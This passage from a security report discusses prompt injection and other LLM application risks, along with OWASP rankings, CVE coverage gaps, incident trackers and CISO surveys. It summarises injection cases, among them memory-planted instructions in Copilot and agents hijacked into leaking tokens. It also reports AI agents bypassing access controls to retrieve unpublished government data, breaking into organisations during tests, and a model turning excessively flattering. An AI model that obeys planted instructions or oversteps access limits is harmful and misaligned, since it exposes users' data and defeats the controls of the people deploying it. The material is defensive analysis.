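Incident records can also distort rankings when an attack's cause and result fall into different categories. An attack like EchoLeak starts with injection, one of OWASP's entry points, and ends in disclosure, one of its final harms. If a classifier can choose only one category, it may well choose disclosure, since the victim's report is more likely to describe the lost data than the sentence that tricked the model. Injection would then rank lower in the records, and disclosure higher, than their actual frequency warrants.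 *genai incidents* reduces the problem by storing the attack method in a separate field.

### Does strong defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to what it calls the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

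An attack has to pass through several stages before it becomes a record of prompt injection:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone detects and reports × share that the database labels as injection

Strong defence lowers the share of attempts that succeed, but a low number anywhere else in the formula would also reduce the count. The following two imaginary worlds have the same number of attempts.

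| | Strong defence | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks | 10 (0.1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Detected and reported | 6 (60%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Labelled as injection | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) |

Both worlds produce three records, although one has a hundred times as many victims. Invicti concludes from the low count that "the defenses are working", which would be a serious mistake for a company in the world with more victims.

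OWASP's explanation has some support. The newest models resist most single attempts, and containment can stop a successful injection from doing recordable harm. But Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested, and many companies use weaker models than the top scorers. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, OWASP's explanation depends mainly on containment, and the records would have to show that companies have widely adopted it. The high position of excessive agency suggests that many have not.

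Companies have spent heavily on preventing data leaks for decades, yet leaks are near the top of the incident records, so effort alone evidently does not keep a risk out of them. Defences would have to be unusually effective to keep injection out, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's advice to assume that every model will be fooled.

#### Easier routes for attackers

Criminals may not need prompt injection. In the LiteLLM, Drift and Vercel cases, stolen credentials and tampered software gave intruders reliable access without having to guess how a model would react. The injections Google found on the public web were mostly crude, which also fits this explanation. If this is the main reason for the low count, it could rise quickly once companies protect their keys better or give agents more valuable permissions.

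#### Attacks that nobody detects or reports

A successful injection can look like normal work because the agent acts with an employee's access rights, and an attack like ShadowLeak may leave no trace in the victim's records. A vendor may also decide there is no flaw to report, as Anthropic did after Rehberger's attack on Auto Mode. There is no good estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed.

#### Databases without a suitable label

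GitHub's security advisories are public notices about flaws in software packages. The advisory database records the affected package, the severity and the type of coding weakness, but it has no field for whether a language model is involved. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the database and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms.

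One of these advisories concerns spacy-llm, a package for processing text with LLMs. An attacker could run code through the templates that the package uses to build prompts. The database correctly classifies this as code injection, the most frequent weakness in the study, but that label doesn't show that prompts or model output are involved. The standard catalogue of weaknesses has included prompt injection since 2024, but it is not among the ten most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories.

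Two of the researchers then read 100 advisories on packages that were, or might be, associated with LLMs. They assigned OWASP's 2025 categories by hand, and 37% of the advisories received more than one. Supply chain applied to 44% of the advisories, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. Prompt injection came third here but was outside the top ten in OWASP's count.

The comparison is imperfect because Shifat and colleagues studied flaws in open-source packages, while OWASP's records also include harms. Supply chain was almost certain to rank high, because other software may depend on any package in the database. With a sample of 100, the true share for prompt injection could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. Still, the study shows that people can find prompt injection in existing records when they look for it and are allowed to assign a record to several categories.

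Sorting such records is also partly a matter of opinion. Before the two researchers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of work, but OWASP's classifiers had to make the same difficult choices thousands of times.

Poor labels probably account for part of the gap between prompt injection's top rank and its low incident count. The best-documented thefts are also consistent with attackers using easier routes. Strong defences may contribute too, but the low count is not evidence that they do. OWASP has better reasons to keep prompt injection first: models are not guaranteed to separate instructions from data, researchers keep breaking commercial products, and the potential damage grows as agents gain more tools.

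### Data that would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Logs of attempted and successful injections at similar companies with different defences | Many attempts everywhere, but far more successes where defences are weak |
| Easier routes | The same logs, and investigators' findings on how intruders got in | Few serious attempts, even where defences are weak |
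| Undetected or unreported attacks | An outside review of old agent logs at randomly chosen companies | Successful injections that nobody had noticed or published |
| Poor labels | OWASP's 6,639 records, with people assigning several categories to each | Many more records that involve injection |

The test for poor labels is the easiest to run, because OWASP already has the records and people would need to read only a random sample. Logs from many companies are much harder to get, since they contain private data and may reveal failures companies would rather not publish. A single company can still measure its own detection by planting harmless instructions in test emails and documents, then counting how many of the successful ones its monitoring catches.

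A new European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may provide some of the missing data. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. If the authorities publish enough detail, the reports could help separate flaws that criminals use from flaws that only researchers have demonstrated. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, the law covers products, not the way a company deploys an agent. If the kitchen shop lets its assistant refund any amount and an attacker exploits this with a planted review, the product may have no vulnerability for its manufacturer to report.

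## Why the threat picture is hard to keep current

A security team usually learns about new threats to ordinary software by checking new CVE identifiers against a list of the products it runs. This check misses many threats to LLM applications. The *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* from OWASP (2026) covers eight major incidents, only one of which had a CVE.

### Failures without an identifier

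A CVE gives a flaw a single name so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each record must name at least one affected product and should list the repaired versions. The Flowise flaw fits this format well because an update removed it completely.

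A weakness in a model's behaviour is hard to reproduce and hard to fix completely. Suppose a kitchen shop's AI assistant follows an attacker's planted instructions in 1 of 500 attempts. Wording that worked once may fail the next time, and other wordings may work. The model's maker can release a version that follows such instructions less often, but cannot identify one that never does.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE for a model would usually just repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA would rather assign CVEs to the software around the model, where someone can fix the flaw. It allows a possible exception for a deliberately poisoned model, since customers could identify the affected file and stop using it. NVIDIA supplies AI models, so it has an interest in this question, but the CVE Program's AI working group also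 found that most problems arise in applications. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group has drafted a guide to when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE.

Many failures also come from how a company sets up a product. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that many of the risks in OWASP's review came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design. The CVE rules generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they generally exclude well-documented changes by an authorised user, such as raising an assistant's refund limit.

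In another case from the review, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The chatbots were the attackers' tools, so a CVE for either one would not have helped the agencies find what to repair.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack GitHub-connected agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and stole access keys or tokens from each. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of them published a warning or a CVE, so customers on older versions were not told they were at risk.

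Even a flaw with a CVE may now come with less information. The US National Vulnerability Database once aimed to add details, such as severity scores and affected products, to every CVE. Since 15 April 2026, it has done this only for priority cases, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The database still lists the rest, but a flaw in a little-known AI package may have only the details that the CVE's issuer supplied.

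### Disagreements about what counts

In January 2026, the researcher John Russell published four problems with Microsoft Copilot, including a leaked system prompt and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Data Theft One Click* reports that Microsoft closed his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* explains that they disagreed because Russell counted any manipulation of the AI beyond its intended limits as a security problem, while Microsoft required a clear breach of a security boundary.

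Microsoft's definition makes sense for a system prompt that contains nothing secret. Running commands in a sandbox may also do little harm if the sandbox holds only the user's own files and has no network access. But a company that puts confidential rules in a prompt could lose something valuable through a flaw the vendor does not recognise.

The CVE rules give the vendor considerable influence over such disputes. The organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is public and the vendor refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide. If the flaw is unpublished and the vendor rejects it, the researcher has to start a dispute.

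Another CVE rule may exclude many attacks on AI safeguards. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count as a vulnerability unless the method of defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Anthropic described Claude Code's Auto Mode in similar terms after Rehberger's attack. Customers whose developers rely on Auto Mode need to know about the attack even if it doesn't qualify for a CVE.

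### Models that change without notice

A provider can change a hosted model, its instructions or its filters at any time without changing the product name or screen the customer sees. When a company installs software on its own computers, by contrast, it can record the version and decide when to update.

On 7 January 2026, Microsoft enabled Anthropic's Claude models by default inside Copilot for most business customers, according to HackingPassion. Russell had found that Claude refused the methods that worked on Copilot, so the change might have made Copilot more resistant to those attacks, but it could also have introduced new weaknesses. A test from December would not have covered the new models.

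An update can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and began rolling it back within days. A company that tested ChatGPT only before and after that period could have missed the problem.

Repairs can be just as hard to see. The security company Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 about CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that included a way to plant lasting instructions in a user's Copilot memory through a web page. Microsoft fixed the flaws in mid-August 2026, but TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that nobody outside the company knows how. The planted instructions could survive a password change, so customers would want to know whether the fix also removed instructions already in memory or only blocked new ones.

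Developers who rent a model directly can often choose a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it. Users of a finished assistant usually can't, but they can test it regularly themselves. For example, the shop could send its assistant the same 50 harmless planted instructions every month. If the assistant normally follows 2% of them, it will typically follow one, and the shop could investigate whenever it follows four or more.

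If the attempts are independent, this rule gives a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If an update raises the true rate to 10%, the rule detects the increase about 75% of the time. It would usually miss a rise from 2% to 3%, which would take thousands of attempts to detect reliably.

### Tests that age

A published set of attacks becomes less effective as developers train their models on it. Suppose 40 of the 100 attacks in a test work in January. The developer trains on these attacks, and by June only two work. Meanwhile, attackers have invented techniques that succeed 30% of the time. The success rate on the test has fallen by 95%, but an attacker's chance of success has fallen by only a quarter, from 40% to 30%.

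In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results from August 2026, one technique almost always worked on GPT-5.1 but rarely worked on Sol. Organisers repeat the indirect injection competition so that new participants can look for weaknesses that the stored attacks no longer reveal.

Old tests are still useful for detecting change. The shop can compare results from month to month because its 50 planted instructions stay the same. To learn how well the assistant resists current attackers, the shop also needs new attacks, preferably ones its supplier has never seen.

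### Categories that move

OWASP published its first LLM list in August 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. Each list numbers its categories from LLM01 to LLM10 by rank, so the same number can refer to different categories in different editions.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
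| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
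| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Only LLM01 has kept its meaning in every edition. Some categories also changed scope. The 2025 edition replaced denial of service with the broader category of unbounded consumption, which includes model theft, and dropped insecure plugin design as a separate category. The 2026 edition widened system prompt leakage into hidden context exposure.

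Suppose the shop had 12 open findings about excessive agency in June 2026, all filed under LLM06. In October, a new employee files findings under the 2026 numbers, so LLM06 now contains three findings about costs and LLM03 contains 15 about excessive agency. A chart of LLM06 would show a 75% drop in findings, although findings about excessive agency rose by 25%.

The separate agent list adds another way to misread the chart. If the shop moves five of the 15 findings to the agent list's category for tool misuse, the chart will show excessive agency falling to ten, even though the assistant's permissions have not changed.

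Outside data can cause the same confusion. The charts on *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index of more than 7,000 entries, use the 2025 LLM list, but OWASP's third-quarter 2026 review uses the 2026 list. A company that combines data from the two by category number would put excessive agency and unbounded consumption in the same category.

The shop can avoid this by recording each finding in plain words, such as "refund tool has no upper limit", together with the OWASP category's name and edition. It can then update the OWASP label without losing the history.

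### The tracking bodies and their delays

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies. Its identifiers do not depend on a ranking, so AML.T0051 will still mean LLM prompt injection even if that threat becomes more or less common. This makes ATLAS a good second label for the shop's findings. But it does not show how often attacks happen, and it lists a technique only after the technique has become known and someone has analysed it.

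The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a faster monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry on the CoSnitch vulnerability, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), is dated 18 August. That is within days of the repair but about eight months after Varonis reported the vulnerability to Microsoft.

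The OECD monitor's speed makes it less accurate. The OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) states that the attack needed no user interaction, which Grafana disputes. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls researchers' work on Copilot a "realized" attack. A CISO can use the monitor to learn about a case, but should read the researcher's and vendor's accounts before counting it as an incident.

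OWASP's quarterly reviews select a few cases and suggest remedies. The material comes from online sources and direct reports, and includes research as well as documented attacks (OWASP, 2025). The first review of 2026 covered 1 January to 11 April and came out on 14 April, so its oldest case could have been more than three months old. The second covered the period from 1 April, so anyone adding up the cases has to check the overlap for duplicates.

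OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System rates how severe flaws are and does not track incidents. *OWASP*, an anonymous online profile of the organisation, dates version 0.8 of the system to 19 March 2026. A company that stores the system's scores should record the version, because a later version may score the same flaw differently.

Government agencies publish warnings too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which is more useful for urgent decisions than the full CVE list because it contains only flaws that attackers have used. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, speakers stressed that only a small share of CVEs needs urgent action. But a flaw must have a CVE entry to be listed in KEV, so the catalogue leaves out many failures specific to LLM applications. Japan's IPA, a government technology agency, covers more of them. Its digest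 of events from June 2026 includes a one-click data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot and a harmless-looking code repository that led AI agents to give an attacker remote access.

Legal reporting duties can inform the authorities sooner without informing other companies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers send their 24-hour warnings through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Constantin puts the maximum penalty under the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, whatever caused it, but neither law guarantees that the public will see the reports.

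| Source | What it records | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods and case studies | Until someone has analysed the method |
| AI Incident Database | Reported harms and near misses | Until the press reports them and editors review them |
| OECD monitor | AI events in the news | Days after publication |
| OWASP reviews | Selected attacks and research | Up to about three months, sometimes longer |
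| CISA's KEV | Flaws that attackers have exploited | Until CISA has evidence of exploitation |
| Cyber Resilience Act reports | Actively exploited flaws in products | 24 hours to the authorities, uncertain for the public |

These delays begin only when somebody discloses the event. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed access controls on an Australian government health statistics site and retrieved unpublished totals but no patient records. Notification took 84 days. The tracker also reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Google confirmed this in September 2026 only after journalists asked. Tracking bodies without their own sources could not have warned other companies in the meantime.

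### A routine for a small security team

The shop first needs a list of its AI products, the models behind them if the supplier discloses this, and the tools and data each product can reach. Without it, an employee who reads about a flaw in LiteLLM may not know that the shop's chatbot uses LiteLLM.

| When | What to read | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Suppliers' security notices and release notes, national advisories, and one news-based monitor | Compare them with the list of products |
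| Quarterly | OWASP's review and changes to MITRE ATLAS | Add a few new attacks to the tests, and remove permissions that nobody uses |
| Yearly | New editions of the OWASP lists, contract terms and reporting duties | Update the labels on old findings, and replace tests that no longer reveal anything |

The monthly test with fixed instructions continues alongside this reading, because a supplier's release notes may not mention a change.

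Checking the news once a week is too slow for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, because the reader learns of a new flaw about three and a half days late on average. *Awesome AI Agent Attacks*, a public list, records an attack on LMDeploy, a program for running language models, within 13 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in it. The shop should therefore set up automatic alerts from KEV and its main suppliers, and authorize a named employee to disconnect a tool outside office hours.

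Some events justify a review at once:

- attackers are exploiting a component that the shop uses, or someone has tampered with a package it has installed;
- a supplier with access to the shop's data reports a break-in;
- a researcher publishes a working attack on one of the shop's products, even if the vendor does not consider it a vulnerability;
- a supplier changes the model or turns on a new feature by default;
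- the shop gives an assistant a new tool, a new source of data or permission to act without approval;
- the monthly test reaches its alarm level, or an assistant does something that nobody can explain.

The first step depends on the event. If someone hacks a supplier, the shop should cancel that supplier's access tokens before investigating, because the attacker may still be using them. If the model changes, the shop can rerun its tests while the assistant keeps answering questions, but it should require a person to approve refunds until the results are in.

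## What surveys of chief information security officers show

In surveys, CISOs report what worries them, what they plan to buy and which protections they already use. They cannot report attacks that nobody noticed, so surveys are weak evidence of how common attacks are. Surveys are better evidence of how much AI concerns security leaders compared with their other problems, and whether they have acted on those concerns.

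Five surveys from 2026 give the broadest view. Proofpoint (2026), which sells email and data security, commissioned the research firm Censuswide to survey 100 CISOs in each of 16 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, has the largest sample, but many of the executives surveyed work outside security. IANS (2026), a research company that advises CISOs, ran a small survey with the recruiters Artico Search. *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) presents a survey by the consulting firm BCG and GLG, a company that connects clients with experts. *2026 CISO Leadership Perspectives* (2026) covers members of the CISO communities that the research company Gartner organises.

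| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | May 2026, published in September | 1,600 CISOs | Is generative AI a security risk to your organisation? | 78% say yes, up from 60% in 2025 |
| PwC | May to July 2026, published in October | 3,934 executives in 71 countries | Which threats are you least prepared for? | 50% of security leaders include attacks on AI systems |
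| IANS and Artico Search | April and May 2026, published in August | 113 CISOs | How high is your AI risk today, from 1 to 10? | 3.7 on average with mature AI security, 7.8 with low maturity |
| BCG and GLG | March 2026, published in August | 302 security leaders, 70 of them for this question | Which controls do you use to secure AI? | 23% monitor or log agents |
| Gartner | Published in March 2026 | 1,085 CISOs | What are your priorities this year? | "Enabling and protecting AI" comes first |

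Most respondents answered before late July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. CISOs may worry more about agents now than they did when surveyed.

### More work, but not much more help

In the survey behind Proofpoint's *The risk has moved* (2026), 79% of CISOs say they are expected to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. Yet 86% say they have adequate resources for their security goals in general. Since the two shares add up to 165%, at least 65% of the CISOs must have given both answers.

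The answers are compatible, because a security team can have enough people for its present work and still expect no extra help when the company adds AI agents. In Proofpoint's British results, the shortfall covers the next two years, so it is partly a forecast. Money may also not be the main shortage. In Gartner's *Top 3 Priorities for CISOs in 2026* (2026), which extends the same survey to 1,600 responses, 52% name a lack of skills as an obstacle to enabling and protecting AI, and 56% name the quickly changing landscape.

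Survey respondents also differ on who is responsible for AI risk. Only 17% of the chief executives and security and risk leaders in PwC's survey say that the CISO or the security function is accountable for AI. Another 29% name the technology function, and 26% name a dedicated AI leader or team. A CISO may therefore do much of the work on a risk for which someone else is formally accountable. Patrick Joyce, Proofpoint's resident CISO, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that CISOs "can't own the risk alone".

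### Trust in controls, distrust of employees

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Proofpoint Report* (2026), 86% of the CISOs believe their controls effectively mitigate the risks from AI, online software and modern work patterns. But 76% think employees are likely to use AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. The two groups overlap, so at least 62% must believe both.

One reason may be that the first question covers three subjects at once, so a CISO with strong controls on online software and weak ones on chatbots could still say yes. The second question is only about whether employees *could* expose data. If the kitchen shop's CISO expects staff to paste customer lists into a chatbot and has software that blocks most of these attempts, both answers are accurate.

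The answers may also reflect whom the CISOs are judging, since the controls are largely their own work and employees' behaviour is not. Another pair of answers from the same survey is harder to explain by wording. 56% of the CISOs say their organisation is unprepared for a targeted attack, so at least 42% of all those surveyed consider it unprepared even though they trust its controls.

Confidence was lower in a different survey with a more specific question, which Proofpoint (2026) published in April. More than half of organisations were not fully confident that their AI security controls would detect a compromised AI system. Even slight doubt would count as "not fully confident", and the respondents were different people. Still, companies can test detection, and the April result suggests that the 86% should not count as evidence that the controls work.

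### Unprepared for data poisoning

PwC's respondents also chose the AI-enabled attacks they are least prepared for. Autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers) came first, at 53%, followed by adversarial attacks and data poisoning at 52% each. Respondents could name five answers in each question (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*).

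Public records contain few poisoning incidents, and most of the evidence comes from experiments. The answer may still be reasonable, because a company can be badly prepared for something that rarely happens. Companies have had years of practice at recovering from ransomware but hardly any at finding a poisoned document or a model with a backdoor.

Other answers in PwC's survey also suggest weak preparation. The average company has implemented only three of seven data protection measures throughout the organisation, and only 49% of companies have organisation-wide rules for classifying data by sensitivity. A company that does not know what data it has would struggle to notice if someone altered it.

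The 52% figure is little guide to priorities, though, because the question offered only attacks that involve AI. Readers can't tell from it whether these leaders feel less prepared for poisoning than for stolen access tokens, which have caused several well-documented thefts. PwC's label may also have confused respondents, since "AI-enabled" usually describes attacks in which the attacker uses AI, and data poisoning is an attack on somebody else's AI.

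### Risk today and confidence about tomorrow

IANS asked CISOs to rate their present risk and their risk over the next 24 months separately, and the two ratings were associated with different factors. Ratings of present risk were lower at companies with more mature AI security, meaning better-developed protections. CISOs with mature programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with low-maturity programmes.

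Maturity was much less closely linked to optimism about the future. Optimistic and pessimistic CISOs differed by only 12 percentage points on maturity, but by more than 30 on several questions about the organisation.

| What the CISO reports | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership has a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clear | 74% | 40% |
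| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The CISO owns the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |

IANS emphasises leadership's understanding, although the gap for clear ownership is slightly larger (34 points against 32). Both are plausible reasons for confidence. The shop's controls protect the assistant it has now, but in two years it may have agents that it hasn't chosen yet. Their safety will depend on whether the directors listen when the CISO asks for a delay or more money.

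The way the ratings were collected could also explain these results. The same person rated the company's maturity, risk, leaders and future, and nobody checked the ratings against tests or breaches. A CISO who thinks the security programme is good will naturally rate the risk as low, so the difference between 3.7 and 7.8 may partly reflect the same opinion given in two answers. Similarly, a CISO who gets on well with the board may feel optimistic and also describe the board as well informed.

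The sample is small as well. If the 113 CISOs divided evenly into optimists and pessimists, chance could plausibly produce a gap of about 18 points on any question. The 32-point gap for leadership is well above that. The 12-point gap for maturity is below it, so maturity might have no connection with optimism, or a stronger one than IANS found. The survey is good evidence that leadership matters to CISOs' confidence, but weaker evidence that it matters more than controls do.

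### Policies are more common than tests

In Proofpoint's survey, 85% of CISOs said that enabling the safe use of AI assistants and automation is a top priority. Far fewer companies have the protections this would require. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* (2026) gives figures for policies and adversarial testing (red-teaming), and BCG asked about particular controls.

| Protection in place | Share | Survey |
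|---|---|---|
| A dedicated AI policy | 66% | IANS |
| Formal AI governance processes | 41% | BCG |
| Adversarial testing of AI systems | 29% | IANS |
| Monitoring or logging of agents | 23% | BCG |
| Limits on what agents may do | 17% | BCG |
| Detection of prompt injection | 16% | BCG |

At least 37% of the companies in the IANS survey have a policy but have never tested their AI systems. Testing is harder because it requires skills that many CISOs say they lack, whereas a few people can write a policy in a week. The lack of testing matters because 74% of the AI environments in the survey draw on outside sources, where attackers can plant instructions.

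The BCG figures need caution, although headlines and presentations often use them. BCG's article describes a survey of about 300 leaders and then gives the 23% as a share of "respondents", but the slides show that only 70 people answered the question about controls. The 23% therefore represents about 16 people. If the 70 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 34%. Another 37% were piloting agent monitoring in March, and some of those pilots have probably become permanent since.

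BCG also reports that companies with more of these controls suffered less from AI-related threats. It compared 18 respondents with at least seven controls to 26 with three or fewer. In the smaller group, each respondent accounts for almost six percentage points. The controls may well help, but companies that can afford seven of them probably have better security in other ways too.

Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) found that 78% of 650 CISOs surveyed had created dedicated security teams for AI agents, a very different result from BCG's. Splunk sells monitoring software. Such teams would presumably need logs of what the agents have done. The small BCG sample cannot explain the whole difference, since even 34% is far below 78%. Perhaps many CISOs counted a couple of existing employees with a new duty as a dedicated team. The BCG question is more informative because it covers a specific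 control and separates pilots from controls in use.

### Who asks and who answers

Most sponsors of these surveys sell products or services that the results make more attractive. The web page for Proofpoint's *2026 Voice of the CISO* (2026) presents the 78% figure and then promotes the company's products. PwC and BCG sell security advice. Steve Martano of Artico Search criticises vendor research because it "reflects the supply side of the equation". But IANS sells advice to CISOs, and its conclusion that companies need better-informed leaders and clearer governance suits that business.

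A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers go into the press release. Some of Proofpoint's findings are not especially good for sales, which makes them somewhat more credible. For example, the share of CISOs expecting a material cyberattack within a year fell from 76% to 61%, and the share reporting a material loss of data fell from 66% to 53%.

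A survey described as a CISO survey may also include many people with other job titles. KPMG's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) refers to "our CISO survey", but only 13% of its 310 American respondents held that title, and more than half were senior or executive vice presidents for cybersecurity. In the survey, 56% rated AI as a high-impact threat among emerging technologies. The respondents who were not CISOs may know as much about security as a CISO, but many of them do not have to weigh AI against every other risk.

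International averages can hide large differences between countries. Proofpoint's British CISOs were less worried about generative AI than the average (71%), and the share expecting a material attack rose from 63% to 74% while the global figure fell. Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026) reports that concern about generative AI was highest in India. National figures can also be unstable. In Proofpoint (2026), the share of Indian CISOs reporting material data loss fell from 99% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, and real security rarely improves that much in a year. Each national sample has 100 people, so a result can easily be off by nine points through chance, and people in some countries may agree with survey statements more readily than people in others.

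### How the options shape the ranking

CISOs surveyed by Gartner ranked "enabling and protecting AI" first when it was initially offered as an option, so its absence from the previous year's top five is not evidence of how much they cared about AI in 2025. Gartner also split the previous winner, cyber resilience, into two options, one about managing risk and one about organisational resilience. Splitting an option can change the winner by itself. Suppose 30 of 100 CISOs would choose cyber resilience and 25 would choose AI. If the 30 divide evenly between the two new options, each gets 15 votes and AI wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

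The top option also covers different goals. A CISO could choose it to help the sales department introduce an assistant, protect that assistant from prompt injection, or buy AI tools for the security team. Only the second goal is clearly a response to threats against LLM applications.

PwC changed its question as well. The previous edition, *New world, new rules*, counted each leader's top three threats, while the new edition counts the top five. If leaders chose at random from 12 threats, the number listed in the previous edition's results, each threat would appear in 25% of top threes and 42% of top fives. So the rise from 33% to 40% for cloud threats may not reflect greater concern. Attacks on AI systems rank first in the new edition, but this cannot count as a change since last year because the previous results did not list them.

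Question wording can even make the same group look relaxed or alarmed. In a survey by the company CSC, described in *How AI is Affecting Enterprise Security Leaders* (2026), 73% of respondents saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for cybersecurity, but 98% were concerned about giving outside AI systems access to company data.

### What counts as an attack

Estimates of how many companies have already suffered an AI attack range from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), from the security-testing company Cobalt, is near the bottom. The estimate from DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, is near the top. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in how an attack is defined.

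| Survey | What it counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | "AI-enabled attacks", including shadow AI and data leaked to AI tools | 89% |
| DigiCert | AI-related incidents or the discovery of AI-related vulnerabilities | 78% |
| Proofpoint, April | AI incidents | About half |
| IBM | Breaches that targeted AI models or applications | Just over 20% |
| Cobalt | LLM security incidents | About 20% |

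BCG's total would include a case where an employee pasted a contract into an unapproved chatbot, even though nobody attacked the company. In DigiCert's headline, 78% reported "incidents", but that figure also includes companies that found a flaw and fixed it before anyone used it. IBM's figure is the closest to a count of real attacks on AI systems, although it covers only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind.

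News reports can add further errors. Cybersecurity Dive writes that 78% of the CISOs Proofpoint surveyed consider generative AI a "major" security risk, but Proofpoint's published result does not include the word "major". In PwC's survey, 52% of respondents included adversarial AI attacks when choosing up to five AI-enabled attacks, but Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that 52% called them the biggest gap in preparedness. In the question about all threats, 50% chose attacks on AI systems.

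### Worry costs nothing

Spending is a better sign of a CISO's priorities than agreement that something is a risk, because money spent on one threat can't be spent on another. When PwC asked what was influencing spending, security for AI and autonomous agents came third, at 45%, behind data protection (51%) and defence against AI-enabled attacks (46%). The differences are small, but attacks on AI systems led the list of preparedness gaps by ten points, and AI security has no such lead as an influence on spending.

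Spending figures are hard to interpret because "AI" in a security budget often means AI tools for defenders. In KPMG's survey, 70% of respondents devote more than 11% of their cybersecurity budget to "AI-related initiatives", which could be mostly software that looks for intruders. Gartner's finding that 43% plan to spend on AI products and services is ambiguous in the same way. Muncaster gives a more useful breakdown of PwC's results for AI security: 42% prioritise responsible governance, 38% prioritise making AI platforms harder to attack, and 35% prioritise supply-chain security.

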